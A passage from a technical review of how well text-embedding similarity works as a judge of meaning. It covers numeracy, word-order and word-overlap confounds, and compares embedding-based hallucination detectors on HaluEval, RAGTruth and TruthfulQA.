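| Four digits with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5 |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1 |
| One digit divided by 10 | 0.8 | 61.6 |
| One digit divided by 100 | 0.08 | 58.3 |
| One digit times 1,000 | 8000 | 50.5 |
| Percentage | 8% | 59.7 |

The best single result was 74.2 percent, by NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. The same model scored 49.1 percent on four-digit numbers. Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because guessing on 1,000 questions would usually score from 47 to 53 percent.

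The difficulty may come partly from how models split text into tokens. A number such as 1,100 can become three tokens, "1", "," and "100", none of which represents the size of the full number. But tokenization is not the full explanation, because writing the numbers out as words raised accuracy only slightly. Deng and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of significant figures rose. The table shows one exception. Both 8000 and 0.8 have one significant figure, but the score for 8000 is close to chance.

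Training on financial text did not help either. Fin-E5, a commercial model made by further training an open model on financial data, scored 51.7 percent on the original set, compared with 51.5 percent for the open model.

The published version of the paper, *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2026), gives separate results for "above" and "below" questions. One model built on a language model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, was right on 67 percent of "above" questions and 35 percent of "below" questions. A wrong answer to a "below" question means choosing the larger number, so the model chose the larger number on 65 percent of those questions, almost as often as on "above" questions. Its choices depended on the size of the number, but hardly at all on whether the question asked for more or less. Eleven of the 13 models did better on "above" questions.

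The published version also reports tests with 10 and 100 candidate answers per question, and the best model still had a precision of only about 53 percent. The low scores therefore did not result from having just two answers to choose from.

All these tests require a model to compare sizes. To decide whether 220 or 180 is "above 200", the model has to relate each number to 200 and take account of the word "above". A judge that checks an answer against its source often has a simpler task. If the source gives a ratio of 180 and the answer gives 220, the judge only has to detect that the number has changed. A model could do this even if it failed EmbedNum-1K completely.

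The test by Opitz and Michail, where cosine similarity was right 67 percent of the time, is closer to that simpler task because it compares measurements directly, without a question about them. The models and number formats differed, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the gap would make sense if words like "above" add to the difficulty.

In another, more direct test of whether an embedding model detects a change, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, each with a different number from 1 to 1,000. They used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compare versions with neighbouring numbers, and the cosines were almost all close to 1. When they embedded the numbers alone, the cosines were lower and more widely spread, so the surrounding words had made the numbers harder to tell apart.

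A judge with a threshold loose enough to allow ordinary rewording would therefore probably miss a number that is wrong by one. The experiment does not cover larger errors, such as 570 instead of 57, or show how often a judge would miss them.

Deng and colleagues removed the context from the questions, shortening them to the form "Which number is above 200?", and report that models generally did better. All six models built on language models improved, by about one to six points, but four of the five older encoders did slightly worse. Less context therefore helps only if the model represents the number's size well enough.

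### Currencies, names and word order

*Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models* (Sudevan, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that they fail to match a currency's name, symbol and abbreviation. An answer with "€50" could therefore score lower than it should against a source with "50 euros". The models also linked certain currencies more strongly to stories of risk or poverty, and changing the currency could reverse a prediction that a borrower would default.

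Sudevan and colleagues treat these results mainly as a fairness problem. They show that changing the currency can affect an embedding, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the amount, but not how often a judge would catch an answer that gives dollars where the source gives euros.

Embedding models can be more sensitive to names than their users want. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) made 20 versions of each of several film plot summaries by replacing the names of people and countries with random ones. They computed the cosine for every pair of versions of the same summary, and the average ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across 19 models. The researchers argue that the cosines should be close to 1 because the versions tell the same story, and they call the shortfall a bias.

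The same sensitivity to names is useful in a judge of truthfulness. An account of relativity that credits Niels Bohr instead of Albert Einstein is false, so its vector should differ from that of the correct account. Manchanda and Shivaswamy recognise this and limit their argument to tasks in which people's identities do not matter.

Their experiment is less informative about the effect of a single wrong name. The film summaries had about 117 words and eight characters or countries on average, so most versions differed in several names at once. The averages are also raw cosines, without the normalisation used for HEROS, so a model with an average of 0.95 may seem less sensitive to names only because it gives high cosines to all texts.

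In a shorter example from the same paper, a character's name seems to outweigh the events of the story. In the original, a man called Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second version rewords the story and calls the man Jelani. In a third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. Eighteen of the 19 models gave the original a higher cosine with the third version than with the second. A judge that used these scores to check a retelling against the original would have favoured the third version, which gets the events wrong. The name may not be the only cause, however, because the second version also changed much of the other wording.

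Reordering the words of a sentence can also change its meaning. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied syntax, the arrangement of words that determines who did what to whom, in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?* Jina AI, which develops embedding models, reports that its model jina-embeddings-v3 produced a cosine of 0.93 between "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and the scrambled version "the Germany Berlin is capital of". The company adds that grammatical changes can greatly alter a sentence's meaning but have little effect on the distance between embeddings.

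The scrambled sentence is weak evidence of a blind spot. It doesn't state a different claim, and most readers would guess its intended meaning, so a high cosine is defensible. Swapping the roles in a sentence is a stricter test. "The bank sued the insurer" and "The insurer sued the bank" contain the same words, so their Jaccard index is 1, but they reverse who sued whom. If a model averaged fixed word vectors, the two sentences would have a cosine of exactly 1. Any difference between their embeddings must come from how the network uses word order and context.

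## Tests that separate wording from meaning

People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, as in "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank rejected the loan", but they replace most of the words when they restate it. In an ordinary test set, reversals therefore share more words with the original than restatements do. If an embedding model gives reversals higher cosines with the original than it gives restatements, word overlap alone could explain the result, which makes it a confounder.

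The early biomedical test by Blagec and colleagues probably has this weakness. Frias argues that intending to avoid it is not enough, because negating a sentence leaves the rest of it unchanged. Frias's first attempt at a balanced test set, written by hand, failed for this reason. The two groups of texts should have had equal overlap with their originals, but one averaged 0.72 and the other 0.52.

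In pairs that researchers collect from existing text, similar wording can go with similar meaning. Among about 1,000 pairs of Quora questions with the same words, 80 percent are paraphrases. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) reports that non-paraphrases also share fewer words than paraphrases in two widely used collections, one of news sentences and one of tweets. A model that measured only wording would do well on those collections but very poorly on handwritten pairs that reverse the meaning with little change in wording.

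### PAWS

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, whether or not they are paraphrases. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and kept the result if a language model scored it as natural enough. This can turn "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York". Most swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced paraphrases with small changes in wording or order. Five people judged whether the sentences in each pair were paraphrases.

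The researchers then tested BERT, a language model, as a cross-encoder. After training on ordinary Quora pairs, it classified over 90 percent of such pairs correctly but only 33 percent of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31 percent of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that labels every pair a paraphrase. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on PAWS pairs to 85 percent.

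A complete test needs sentence pairs with the same meaning and with different meanings, each in both close and distant wording. PAWS covers two of these four combinations, since its closely worded pairs include both paraphrases and sentences that differ in meaning. Frias credits it with only the latter, which earlier collections lacked. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) addresses a third combination by collecting paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

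### A two-by-two design

Frias tested all four combinations in one experiment, using two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are the same, and deciding whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has ten original texts, called anchors, and each anchor has four variants, one for each combination. Pairing each anchor with its variants gives 80 pairs across the two tasks. A language model generated the variants, and Frias matched their word overlap before running any embedding model on them.

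The table shows the design with invented sentences and invented cosines. The anchor is "Save the old logs before the upgrade."

| | Close wording (overlap 0.71) | Distant wording (overlap 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Store the old logs before the upgrade." Cosine 0.92 | "Archive earlier records, then install the new version." Cosine 0.67 |
| Opposite decision | "Delete the old logs before the upgrade." Cosine 0.87 | "Wipe earlier records, then install the new version." Cosine 0.62 |

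In this example, wording similar to the anchor's adds 0.25 to the cosine, and keeping the same decision adds 0.05. People tend to write opposites in similar wording and agreements in different wording, so a naive test contains only those two variants. The opposite scores 0.87 and the agreement 0.67. If every anchor follows this pattern, the AUROC for ranking agreements above opposites is 0.

Comparing variants within a column reverses the result. The agreement has a higher cosine than the opposite in both close wording (0.92 versus 0.87) and distant wording (0.67 versus 0.62), so the AUROC is 1 in both columns. The naive test ranks the opposite above the agreement whenever close wording raises the cosine by more than an unchanged meaning does, even if the encoder always responds to meaning.

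Frias tested seven embedding models in nine configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as the number of dimensions kept. Each configuration ran on two tasks, giving 18 results for each comparison.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Naive: distant agreements against close opposites | exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the rest |
| Same against opposite decision, with overlap held fixed | 0.440 to 0.815 |
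| Close against distant wording, with the decision held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |

Each task has ten agreements and ten opposites, so even an AUROC of 0.040 means the opposite had the higher cosine in 96 of 100 pairings. The results of 0.000 are very unlikely to be chance. If each anchor were equally likely to favour its agreement or its opposite, all ten would favour their agreements, or all ten their opposites, only about once in 500 trials.

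*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) reports a similar AUROC, 0.007, for an embedding model that had to rank faithful rewrites above near-copies with one changed fact. This comparison was also naive, because the rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals.

The near-perfect scores for detecting close wording show that the experiment could detect an effect when there was one. They also depend on the gap in overlap between the close and distant groups, which was about 0.64 to 0.68. When Frias split the texts within each group into halves whose overlap differed by only 0.08 to 0.16, the AUROC for wording fell to between 0.62 and 0.93. Even these small differences in wording therefore affected the cosine.

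### What some encoders can detect

The configurations performed very differently when overlap was held fixed. The median AUROC was about 0.74 on the hypothesis task and 0.73 on the constraint task. The configuration used in the deployed software that Frias audited scored close to chance on both, at 0.54 and 0.44.

The AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 mentioned earlier come from a narrower comparison, between complete reversals and paraphrases that each shared about 72 percent of their words with the anchor. A BGE model scored 0.90 on the hypothesis task and 0.79 on the constraint task, and mxbai scored 0.90 and 0.82. The claim that embeddings cannot represent negation is therefore too strong. The wording of the negation also matters. Alshehri and colleagues found a clearer signal in CLIP's text encoder for phrases like "not a dog" than for "no dog".

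These figures are rough because there were only ten texts on each side. The 95 percent confidence interval for BGE's 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 results in this comparison were clearly above chance. Picking the two best of nine configurations also tends to overstate their performance.

### Why a fixed threshold still fails

An encoder can detect reversals within each column and still be a poor judge, because a similarity gate has to use one threshold for both columns. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.90 separates the two close variants but rejects the distant agreement, while a threshold of 0.65 separates the two distant variants but accepts the close opposite. If the gate receives only close opposites and distant agreements, no threshold classifies more than half of them correctly.

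In Frias's data, the best thresholds for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using one threshold for both lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by 0.05 to 0.15. A gate could measure word overlap and adjust its threshold to match, but a fix of this kind did little better than chance on new text.

Frias compared how far a reversal and a full restatement each moved the embedding away from the anchor. Without matched word overlap, the reversal moved it less in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. With matched overlap, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias had briefly taken the 180 cases as evidence that encoders are blind to reversals, then withdrew the claim but kept the figure, arguing that real inputs look like the unmatched ones. The unmatched comparison is therefore a bad test of what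 an encoder represents, but it may be a realistic test of how a gate will behave.

That last step is plausible but poorly supported. Frias inferred what real inputs look like from test sets made within one project, not from the logs of working systems. Results varied even among those sets. Four earlier ones gave naive AUROCs of 0.00, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.29, and the confidence intervals for two of them reached chance. Software that compares customers' questions may also receive pairs more like Quora's, where shared words usually indicate shared meaning.

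The experiment also relied on one annotator to label all the pairs. One person generated the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions, with one language model. Language-model agents, not independent people, reviewed the main claims, and nobody outside the project had replicated the work when Frias published it in August 2026. The inversion doesn't depend much on these details because it follows from the size of the wording effect, but the scores of individual encoders could change considerably with a larger and more varied set.

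### Larger tests with controlled wording

*Sentence Smith* tests the effect of overlap more broadly. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) converted sentences into graphs of who did what to whom, changed one part of each graph and generated a new sentence from it. The changes included negations, antonyms and swapped roles. The researchers then tested whether 29 encoders gave the original a higher cosine similarity with a paraphrase than with the altered sentence. One set of paraphrases came from PAWS and had an average overlap of 0.90 with the originals. ChatGPT wrote the other set, which had an average overlap of 0.40.

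| Encoder | AUROC, paraphrases with overlap 0.90 | AUROC, paraphrases with overlap 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| LaBSE | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| SGPT-125M | 0.73 | 0.41 |

All 29 encoders did worse with the reworded paraphrases, and six fell below an AUROC of 0.5. LaBSE had the highest AUROC in the first set but ranked 21st in the second. The two sets contain different source sentences, which may explain part of the drop. The high scores in the first set may also overstate the encoders' ability, because generating a sentence from a graph often rewords it. The altered sentence may therefore share fewer words with the original than the PAWS paraphrase does, in which case a model that measured only wording could choose correctly.

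*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) compared edits of equal size by inserting either "not" or an article, such as "the", at a random position in a sentence. The added article is the harmless one-word edit missing from the university-grants example. GroNLP, a Dutch encoder, separated the two kinds of edit almost completely on short descriptions of job skills. FastText, an older method, gave the negated sentences higher similarities than those with an extra article. However, random insertion often produces ungrammatical sentences, so the encoders may have been reacting partly to broken grammar.

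### Which changes are hardest to detect

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, called for tests that cover all four combinations of similar or different wording with the same or different meaning. They built 4,757 sets of three photo captions: an original, a reworded version with the same meaning, and a near-copy with a different meaning. An encoder passes a set only if it places the original and the reworded version closer to each other than either is to the near-copy. Random guessing would pass about one set in three.

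Nine text-only encoders passed 91 to 97 percent of the time when the near-copy named a different object, but only 16 to 47 percent of the time when it swapped two objects. People passed 97 percent of the time on the swaps. In one swap, a child who holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake becomes "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

The pass rule combines two comparisons. The first compares the reworded caption and the near-copy with the original, which gives the near-copy the advantage of shared words, as in the naive test. The second compares the original and the near-copy with the reworded caption, and is roughly balanced because both are worded very differently from it. A low score doesn't show which comparison an encoder failed, but a high score shows that it responded to the changed object despite the shared words.

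Rizwan, Haider and colleagues found the same pattern in two newer embedding models with about 8 and 12 billion parameters (*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, 2026). Both models were almost always right when the near-copy named a different person or place. They did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed, for example when open pizza boxes became closed or a motorcycle was parked outside a building instead of inside.

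The largest test with matched overlap concerns changes in word order. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026; not the Deng of the numeracy tests) scored 19 embedding models on 900 English pairs from a multilingual version of PAWS, selected so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had almost exactly the same average overlap. Most models had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Size did not solve the problem, since a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.61.

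The best of Deng's models and the one that reached 0.90 in Frias's comparison both belong to the BGE family, so the kind of edit probably explains much of the gap. Replacing "save" with "delete" puts a new word into the sentence, while most PAWS edits only rearrange the words already there. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since Li and colleagues found that swapped roles misled encoders in 21 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for negations. However, their sentence generator often garbled the sentences with swapped roles, which would have made them easier to tell apart from the originals.

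Deng also tested models that read both sentences together. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of language models had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. Their performance fell to chance when Deng replaced the second sentence with one from another pair. The best ready-made cross-encoder scored 0.94, but two that were trained to rank search results scored only 0.55 and 0.56.

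Deng then used a BGE model to look up entries in two collections. In a collection of Quora questions, the entry with the highest cosine similarity to the query was correct for 86 percent of queries. In a collection of PAWS sentences, this fell to 47 percent for queries whose correct entry had a word-swapped twin with a different meaning. Deng also ran 300 queries for which the collection held only the twin. The correct response was to return nothing, but the system returned the twin for 99 percent of these queries. The model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often such twins occur, which neither Deng nor Frias measured in ordinary use.

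## Detecting hallucinations by distance and direction

How much these blind spots matter in practice depends on the errors chatbots make, so researchers have also tested embedding-based detectors on collections of correct and false answers. Two researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about one collection, HaluEval. Sinha found that a detector set to catch 95 percent of the false answers also flagged every correct one, while Marín found that cosine similarity alone separated correct answers from false ones very well.

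Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made the false answers in *HaluEval* from 10,000 questions in an existing collection, each with a right answer and a supporting passage. They gave ChatGPT all of this and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT did this in two ways for each question, then chose the more plausible result. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened a concert hall in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

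### A threshold set from known hallucinations

Sinha's detector starts with the score described earlier, 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and the source. In the revised version of the paper, the detector compares the answer with each sentence of the source and uses the closest one. If that sentence's cosine similarity to the answer is 0.82, the score is 0.18.

The detector flags every new answer that scores at or above a threshold. Sinha sets this threshold with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples. The developer scores a set of known hallucinations and picks a threshold that would miss only a chosen share of them. With 629 hallucinations and a miss rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the 32nd lowest score, so the detector would miss 31 of them, or 4.9 percent.

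If new hallucinations come from the same source as the 629 examples, the detector should catch about 95 percent of them. This guarantee does not limit how many sound answers the detector flags, and it no longer holds if the developer switches to a chatbot that makes different errors.

Sinha's main results use the average of three scores: the cosine score, an NLI score that rises as entailment becomes less likely, and the share of the answer's content words that have little overlap with the source. The table gives the false positive rates at a target coverage of 95 percent.

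| Test set | Origin of the false answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in answers from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote them on request | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models made errors in ordinary tasks | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made errors in short biographies | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to catch because an answer from another document is usually about a different topic. The detector did much worse on the other sets, where the errors mostly stay on topic.

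The RAGTruth result is the most relevant to practice, because nobody asked the models to make those errors. The detector flagged 57 of only 65 sound answers, or 88 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 77 to 95 percent. The WikiBio rate of 50 percent is much less certain, because about 92 percent of the texts contain hallucinations and only about 19 are sound. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 percent.

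Sinha posted the paper on 17 December 2025 and revised it the next day. The 88 and 50 percent figures come from the first version. The revised version gives false positive rates only for the swapped answers and HaluEval, and shows the RAGTruth results as overlapping score distributions. In the first version, Sinha also claims that the score reverses direction on WikiBio, but the mean scores reported there show no reversal.

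On HaluEval, Sinha also tested each score separately. The cosine score had an AUROC of 0.72, the NLI score 0.81 and the word-matching score 0.65. A classifier that learned to weight all three reached 0.83. All four detectors had a false positive rate of 100 percent at the 95 percent target. The failure therefore wasn't specific to embeddings, since the NLI model, which processes the answer and source together, failed in the same way.

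A detector can have a good AUROC and still fail completely at high coverage. Suppose a test has 100 hallucinations and 100 sound answers. Six of the hallucinations score below every sound answer, and the other 94 score above every sound answer. The AUROC is 0.94, but to catch 95 hallucinations, the threshold has to drop low enough to include one of the six, which also flags all 100 sound answers.

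Sinha's NLI scores had a milder version of this pattern. Sound answers had an average entailment probability of 0.93 and hallucinations 0.42, but some hallucinations scored close to 1. To catch 95 percent of the hallucinations, the detector had to flag every answer that scored below about 0.999, which included nearly all the sound ones.

Five different detectors all had a false positive rate of exactly 100 percent, which is still surprising. The revised paper also describes the decision rule inconsistently. It defines a high score as a sign of hallucination, then flags answers that score at or below the threshold. Taken literally, this rule would flag nearly every sound answer whenever the score works as intended. But it would have done the same with the swapped answers, where the false positive rate was 0 percent, so a simple reversal in the code cannot explain both results.

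### The grounding ratio

To detect answers that ignore their source, Marín divides the answer's angle from the question by its angle from the source, the ratio described earlier. He calls this ratio a grounding index and takes a value above 1 as a sign that the answer used the source.

Suppose that, according to the source, Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that the correct answer is 60 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the source, which gives a ratio of 1.2. The within-frame error "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may lie at nearly the same angles, so it could also score about 1.2. A high ratio is evidence that an answer is close to the source's subject matter, which is weaker than evidence that the source supports the answer.

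In *Semantic Grounding Index* (2025), the paper that introduced the ratio, Marín worked out how far it can vary. Angles on a sphere obey the triangle inequality, which means that the angle between two points cannot exceed the sum of their angles to a third point. If D is the angle between question and source, and s is the angle between answer and source, then

|D/s − 1| ≤ grounding ratio ≤ D/s + 1

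If s is 50 degrees, the ratio must lie between 0.6 and 1.4 when D is 20 degrees, but it can range from 0.2 to 2.2 when D is 60 degrees. The ratio should therefore work better when the question and source are further apart, and Marín's results on 5,000 HaluEval examples fit this prediction. The AUROC was 0.72 for the third of examples with the smallest angle between question and source, 0.77 for the middle third and 0.83 for the third with the largest angle.

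Across five encoders, the average AUROC on HaluEval was 0.806 in the 2025 paper and 0.805 in Marín's 2026 paper. The second figure does not independently confirm the first. The 2026 table is labelled as covering 10,000 examples, but each of its five rows repeats numbers from the 2025 table to three decimal places. Its row for sentence-t5-large has the earlier paper's numbers for MiniLM, and its row for MiniLM has the earlier paper's averages over all five encoders. At least one of the tables must be mislabelled.

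Marín also sorted the HaluEval answers into ten equal groups by their ratio. Nearly all the answers in the lowest group were hallucinations, but so were about 65 percent of those in the highest group. A low ratio was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the ratio was a poor guide to which answers to trust.

### The directional index

The directional index scores an answer without a source document, based on Marín's prediction about the arrows from questions to their answers. The developer collects questions with verified answers, preferably from the field where the detector will be used. A program rescales each pair's arrow to length 1, averages the arrows and rescales the average to length 1. The index for a new answer is the cosine between its arrow and this average, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

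As a two-dimensional example, suppose the average arrow is (−0.6, 0.8) and the question's vector is (1, 0). An answer at (0.6, 0.8) gives the arrow (−0.4, 0.8), which becomes about (−0.45, 0.89) after rescaling. Its index is 0.98, close to the maximum. An answer at (0.8, −0.6) gives an arrow that points mostly the other way, and its index is −0.57. Marín expects answers with invented content to have low values like this one.

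The method relies on a common direction, which is plausible in a narrow field where answers have a similar form but less plausible across a mixed collection. Marín therefore also defines a local version, which averages only the arrows of the 15 verified questions closest to the new one.

Marín compared the directional index with an NLI model on three collections of model-written text that people had checked. On 900 ExpertQA claims labelled by specialists in 32 fields, the index had an AUROC of about 0.70 and the NLI model 0.45. On 102 sentences from the GPT-3 biographies in WikiBio, the index scored 0.13 lower than the NLI model. The two were about equal on 81 passages from FELM.

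Marín attributes the WikiBio result to how its annotators labelled errors. They gave the same label to wholly invented content, which should point in an unusual direction, and to small wrong details, which should not. This explanation is reasonable, but the test cannot confirm it without separate labels for the two kinds of error. The ExpertQA result is good evidence that an embedding-based detector can beat an NLI model on some real errors. However, the NLI model was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it had to judge each answer against the question alone, without source documents.

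### Reconciling the HaluEval results

Marín's cosine baseline reached an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval, while Sinha's cosine score reached 0.72. Despite the similar names, Marín's baseline compares the answer with the question, while Sinha's score compares the answer with its source.

In the 2025 paper on the grounding ratio, Marín measured the gap between correct and false answers, in standard deviations, separately for the angle to the question and the angle to the source. The gap was 1.39 to 1.62 for the angle to the question, depending on the encoder, with false answers closer to the question. It was only 0.38 to 0.45 for the angle to the source. Dividing the first angle by the second gave a gap of 0.92 to 1.28, which for every encoder was smaller than the gap for the question angle alone.

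Sinha's cosine score relies entirely on the weaker of these two comparisons. In Marín's table, the gaps for both angles have the same sign, which suggests that correct answers were further from the source as well as from the question. If so, Sinha's score, which treats distance from the source as a sign of hallucination, would rate the correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

The two researchers also reported different measures, but an AUROC can be converted into an approximate false positive rate at 95 percent coverage if the scores of correct and false answers follow bell curves of equal width.

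| Score | AUROC on HaluEval | Estimated false positive rate at 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the question (Marín) | 0.941 | 29% |
| Grounding ratio (Marín) | 0.805 | 67% |
| Cosine with the source (Sinha) | 0.72 | 79% |

Even Marín's best score would wrongly flag more than a quarter of correct answers at Sinha's setting, and the grounding ratio would wrongly flag two thirds. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the apparent conflict, but not all of it, since Sinha reported a rate of 100 percent where the bell curves predict 79 percent.

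*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) supports the idea behind Sinha's score under different conditions. It reports that the distance between the embeddings of an answer and its source tends to be larger when the answer is a hallucination. The method compares whole distributions of embeddings taken from the language model itself, so it keeps information that a single vector for each text may lose, but it requires access to the model's internal states.

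### The length and form of the answers

HaluEval's correct and false answers also differ in length. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, considered testing their own detector on HaluEval but decided against it. In the question-answering part, the false answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90 percent of the correct answers were shorter than 25 characters, compared with 5 percent of the false ones.

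Based on these figures, a program could do well on HaluEval by checking only the length of each answer. If it flagged every answer of 25 characters or more, it would catch about 95 percent of the false answers and wrongly flag about 10 percent of the correct ones. This is better than the estimated rates for all three scores in the table above.

The instructions to ChatGPT probably caused much of the difference. Li, Cheng and colleagues allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one. Many right answers are only a name or a date, so five extra words can turn a fragment into a full sentence. A full sentence often repeats words from the question, which would bring its vector closer to the question's. This would explain why the false answers in the 2025 paper were closer to their questions, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether those answers used the source.

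The grounding ratio detected more than length in Marín's data. When he divided the answers into three equal groups by length, it still had an AUROC of 0.77 for the shortest, 0.80 for the medium ones and 0.89 for the longest. But lengths vary within each group, and answers of the same length can differ in form. A stricter test would be to rewrite the correct answers as sentences of the same length as the false ones.

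Longer answers are also more likely to be wrong in ordinary use, so a detector that responds to length isn't always relying on an artifact of the test. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had two language models answer questions from three standard collections, without asking for false answers. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were correct. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other. Semantic entropy, which requires sampling several answers, had 0.77 and 0.73. Length is a useful signal for these natural errors, but much weaker than it is for HaluEval's.

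Hiding the source from a detector can show whether it relies on form. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* ran this test on probes trained on a language model's internal states. On questions about long financial documents, a probe given only the answer kept 80.6 percent of the full probe's advantage over the baseline. When the false answers came from another language model instructed to write them, the answer alone worked nearly as well as the question, source and answer together. Neither Sinha nor Marín reports such a test for embedding-based detectors.

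### Whether HaluEval's hallucinations are real

Sinha calls the HaluEval answers "real hallucinations" and contrasts them with synthetic ones made by swapping answers. Friel and Sanyal call the HaluEval answers synthetic because ChatGPT was explicitly told to hallucinate when it wrote them. Their description is more accurate for the question-answering part, where ChatGPT was given the right answer and had to avoid it. Chatbots usually make ordinary errors because they lack the right answer or misread their source.

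A separate part of HaluEval does contain some ordinary errors. Li, Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 normal ChatGPT responses to users' requests, and human annotators found hallucinations in 977 of them. These responses aren't paired with correct answers, so they are less convenient for testing a detector.

*CHORD* (2026) keeps HaluEval's questions but has language models write new answers from the supplied passages. The models are not given HaluEval's fabricated answers, which serve only as a reference for recognising errors. The resulting errors are closer to those of a working system, but the models always receive the right passage, which a real search cannot guarantee.

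ChatGPT selected the most plausible fabricated answers, which should make them harder to detect by content than ordinary errors, but their length makes them easier to detect. Neither Sinha's 100 percent nor Marín's 0.941 is therefore a good estimate of how a detector would perform on ordinary errors.

### False answers written from memory

Marín wanted false answers that no model had been instructed to write, so a person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory. The questions covered nine fields, including programming, medicine, finance and law. Marín paired each false answer with a verified correct one of similar length. The correct answers averaged 55.6 words and the false ones 57.3, so length was at most a weak clue to which answers were false.

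For comparison, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false answers to the same questions, and Marín took another 500 pairs from HaluEval. A pair counted as detected if the correct answer had a higher cosine similarity with the question than the false answer. Guessing would detect half the pairs.

| Encoder | Written by a person (%) | Written by Claude (%) | HaluEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
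| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 95.4 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 97.2 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7 | 73.1 | 96.6 |
| gte-small | 69.3 | 73.6 | 88.4 |

Marín attributes the high scores on HaluEval to traces that a model leaves when it fabricates an answer on request. But Claude also wrote its false answers on request, and they were about as hard to detect as those the person wrote. The cause is more likely something specific to HaluEval, such as its very short correct answers.

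The HaluEval column also conflicts with the 2025 paper. It counts a pair as detected when the correct answer is closer to the question, which happened in 88 to 97 percent of pairs, but the 2025 paper found that the false answers were closer. The two papers used some of the same encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, and Marín does not explain the discrepancy. One of the analyses may have reversed its labels or mismatched its pairs. In the newer analysis, the average cosine between the correct and false answers was only 0.10 in one encoder and 0.11 in another, which is surprisingly low for two answers to the same question.

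The results for the human-written answers depended heavily on the subject. The cosine detected 87.8 percent of pairs in fields that call for explanations of how the world works, but only 56.9 percent in fields where answers follow a standard template, such as a technical specification.

Marín's examples suggest a reason. In one, the person is asked what the GROUP BY command does in the database language SQL and might say that it splits a query across several computers, when it actually groups rows that share a value. This false explanation has the same structure and much of the same technical vocabulary as the correct one. In another, the person is asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works and might describe the repair of misfolded proteins, which brings in words from a different part of biology. The embedding model can respond to these words even though it cannot check the explanation.

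A missed error could be serious in a financial answer. One false answer about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, wrongly states that withdrawals are taxed at a flat 15 percent and that payments are compulsory from the age of 65. Its words all fit the subject, so its vector stays close to the correct answer's.

The NLI model detected only 57.5 percent of the human-written pairs, with an AUROC of 0.54, so cosine similarity was clearly better when neither method had a source. This result favours embeddings on errors that are the same length as the correct answer. But one person wrote all the false answers, and someone else's might be more obvious or more subtle.

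The percentages also don't measure coverage, because the test always supplies one correct and one false answer, whereas a detector in use needs a threshold that works for every question. Some questions have higher cosines with all their answers than other questions do, so a score that often identifies the correct answer in a pair could still be a poor detector. Marín calculated these results from the plain cosine, so they don't test the directional index.

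### When false answers score better

TruthfulQA is a collection of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Marín used one truthful and one false answer for each question to test the prediction that angles cannot separate within-frame errors from correct answers.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine with the question | 0.365 |
| NLI model | 0.311 |
| Directional index, average arrow from all truthful answers | 0.579 |
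| Directional index, tested on answers left out of the average | 0.535 |
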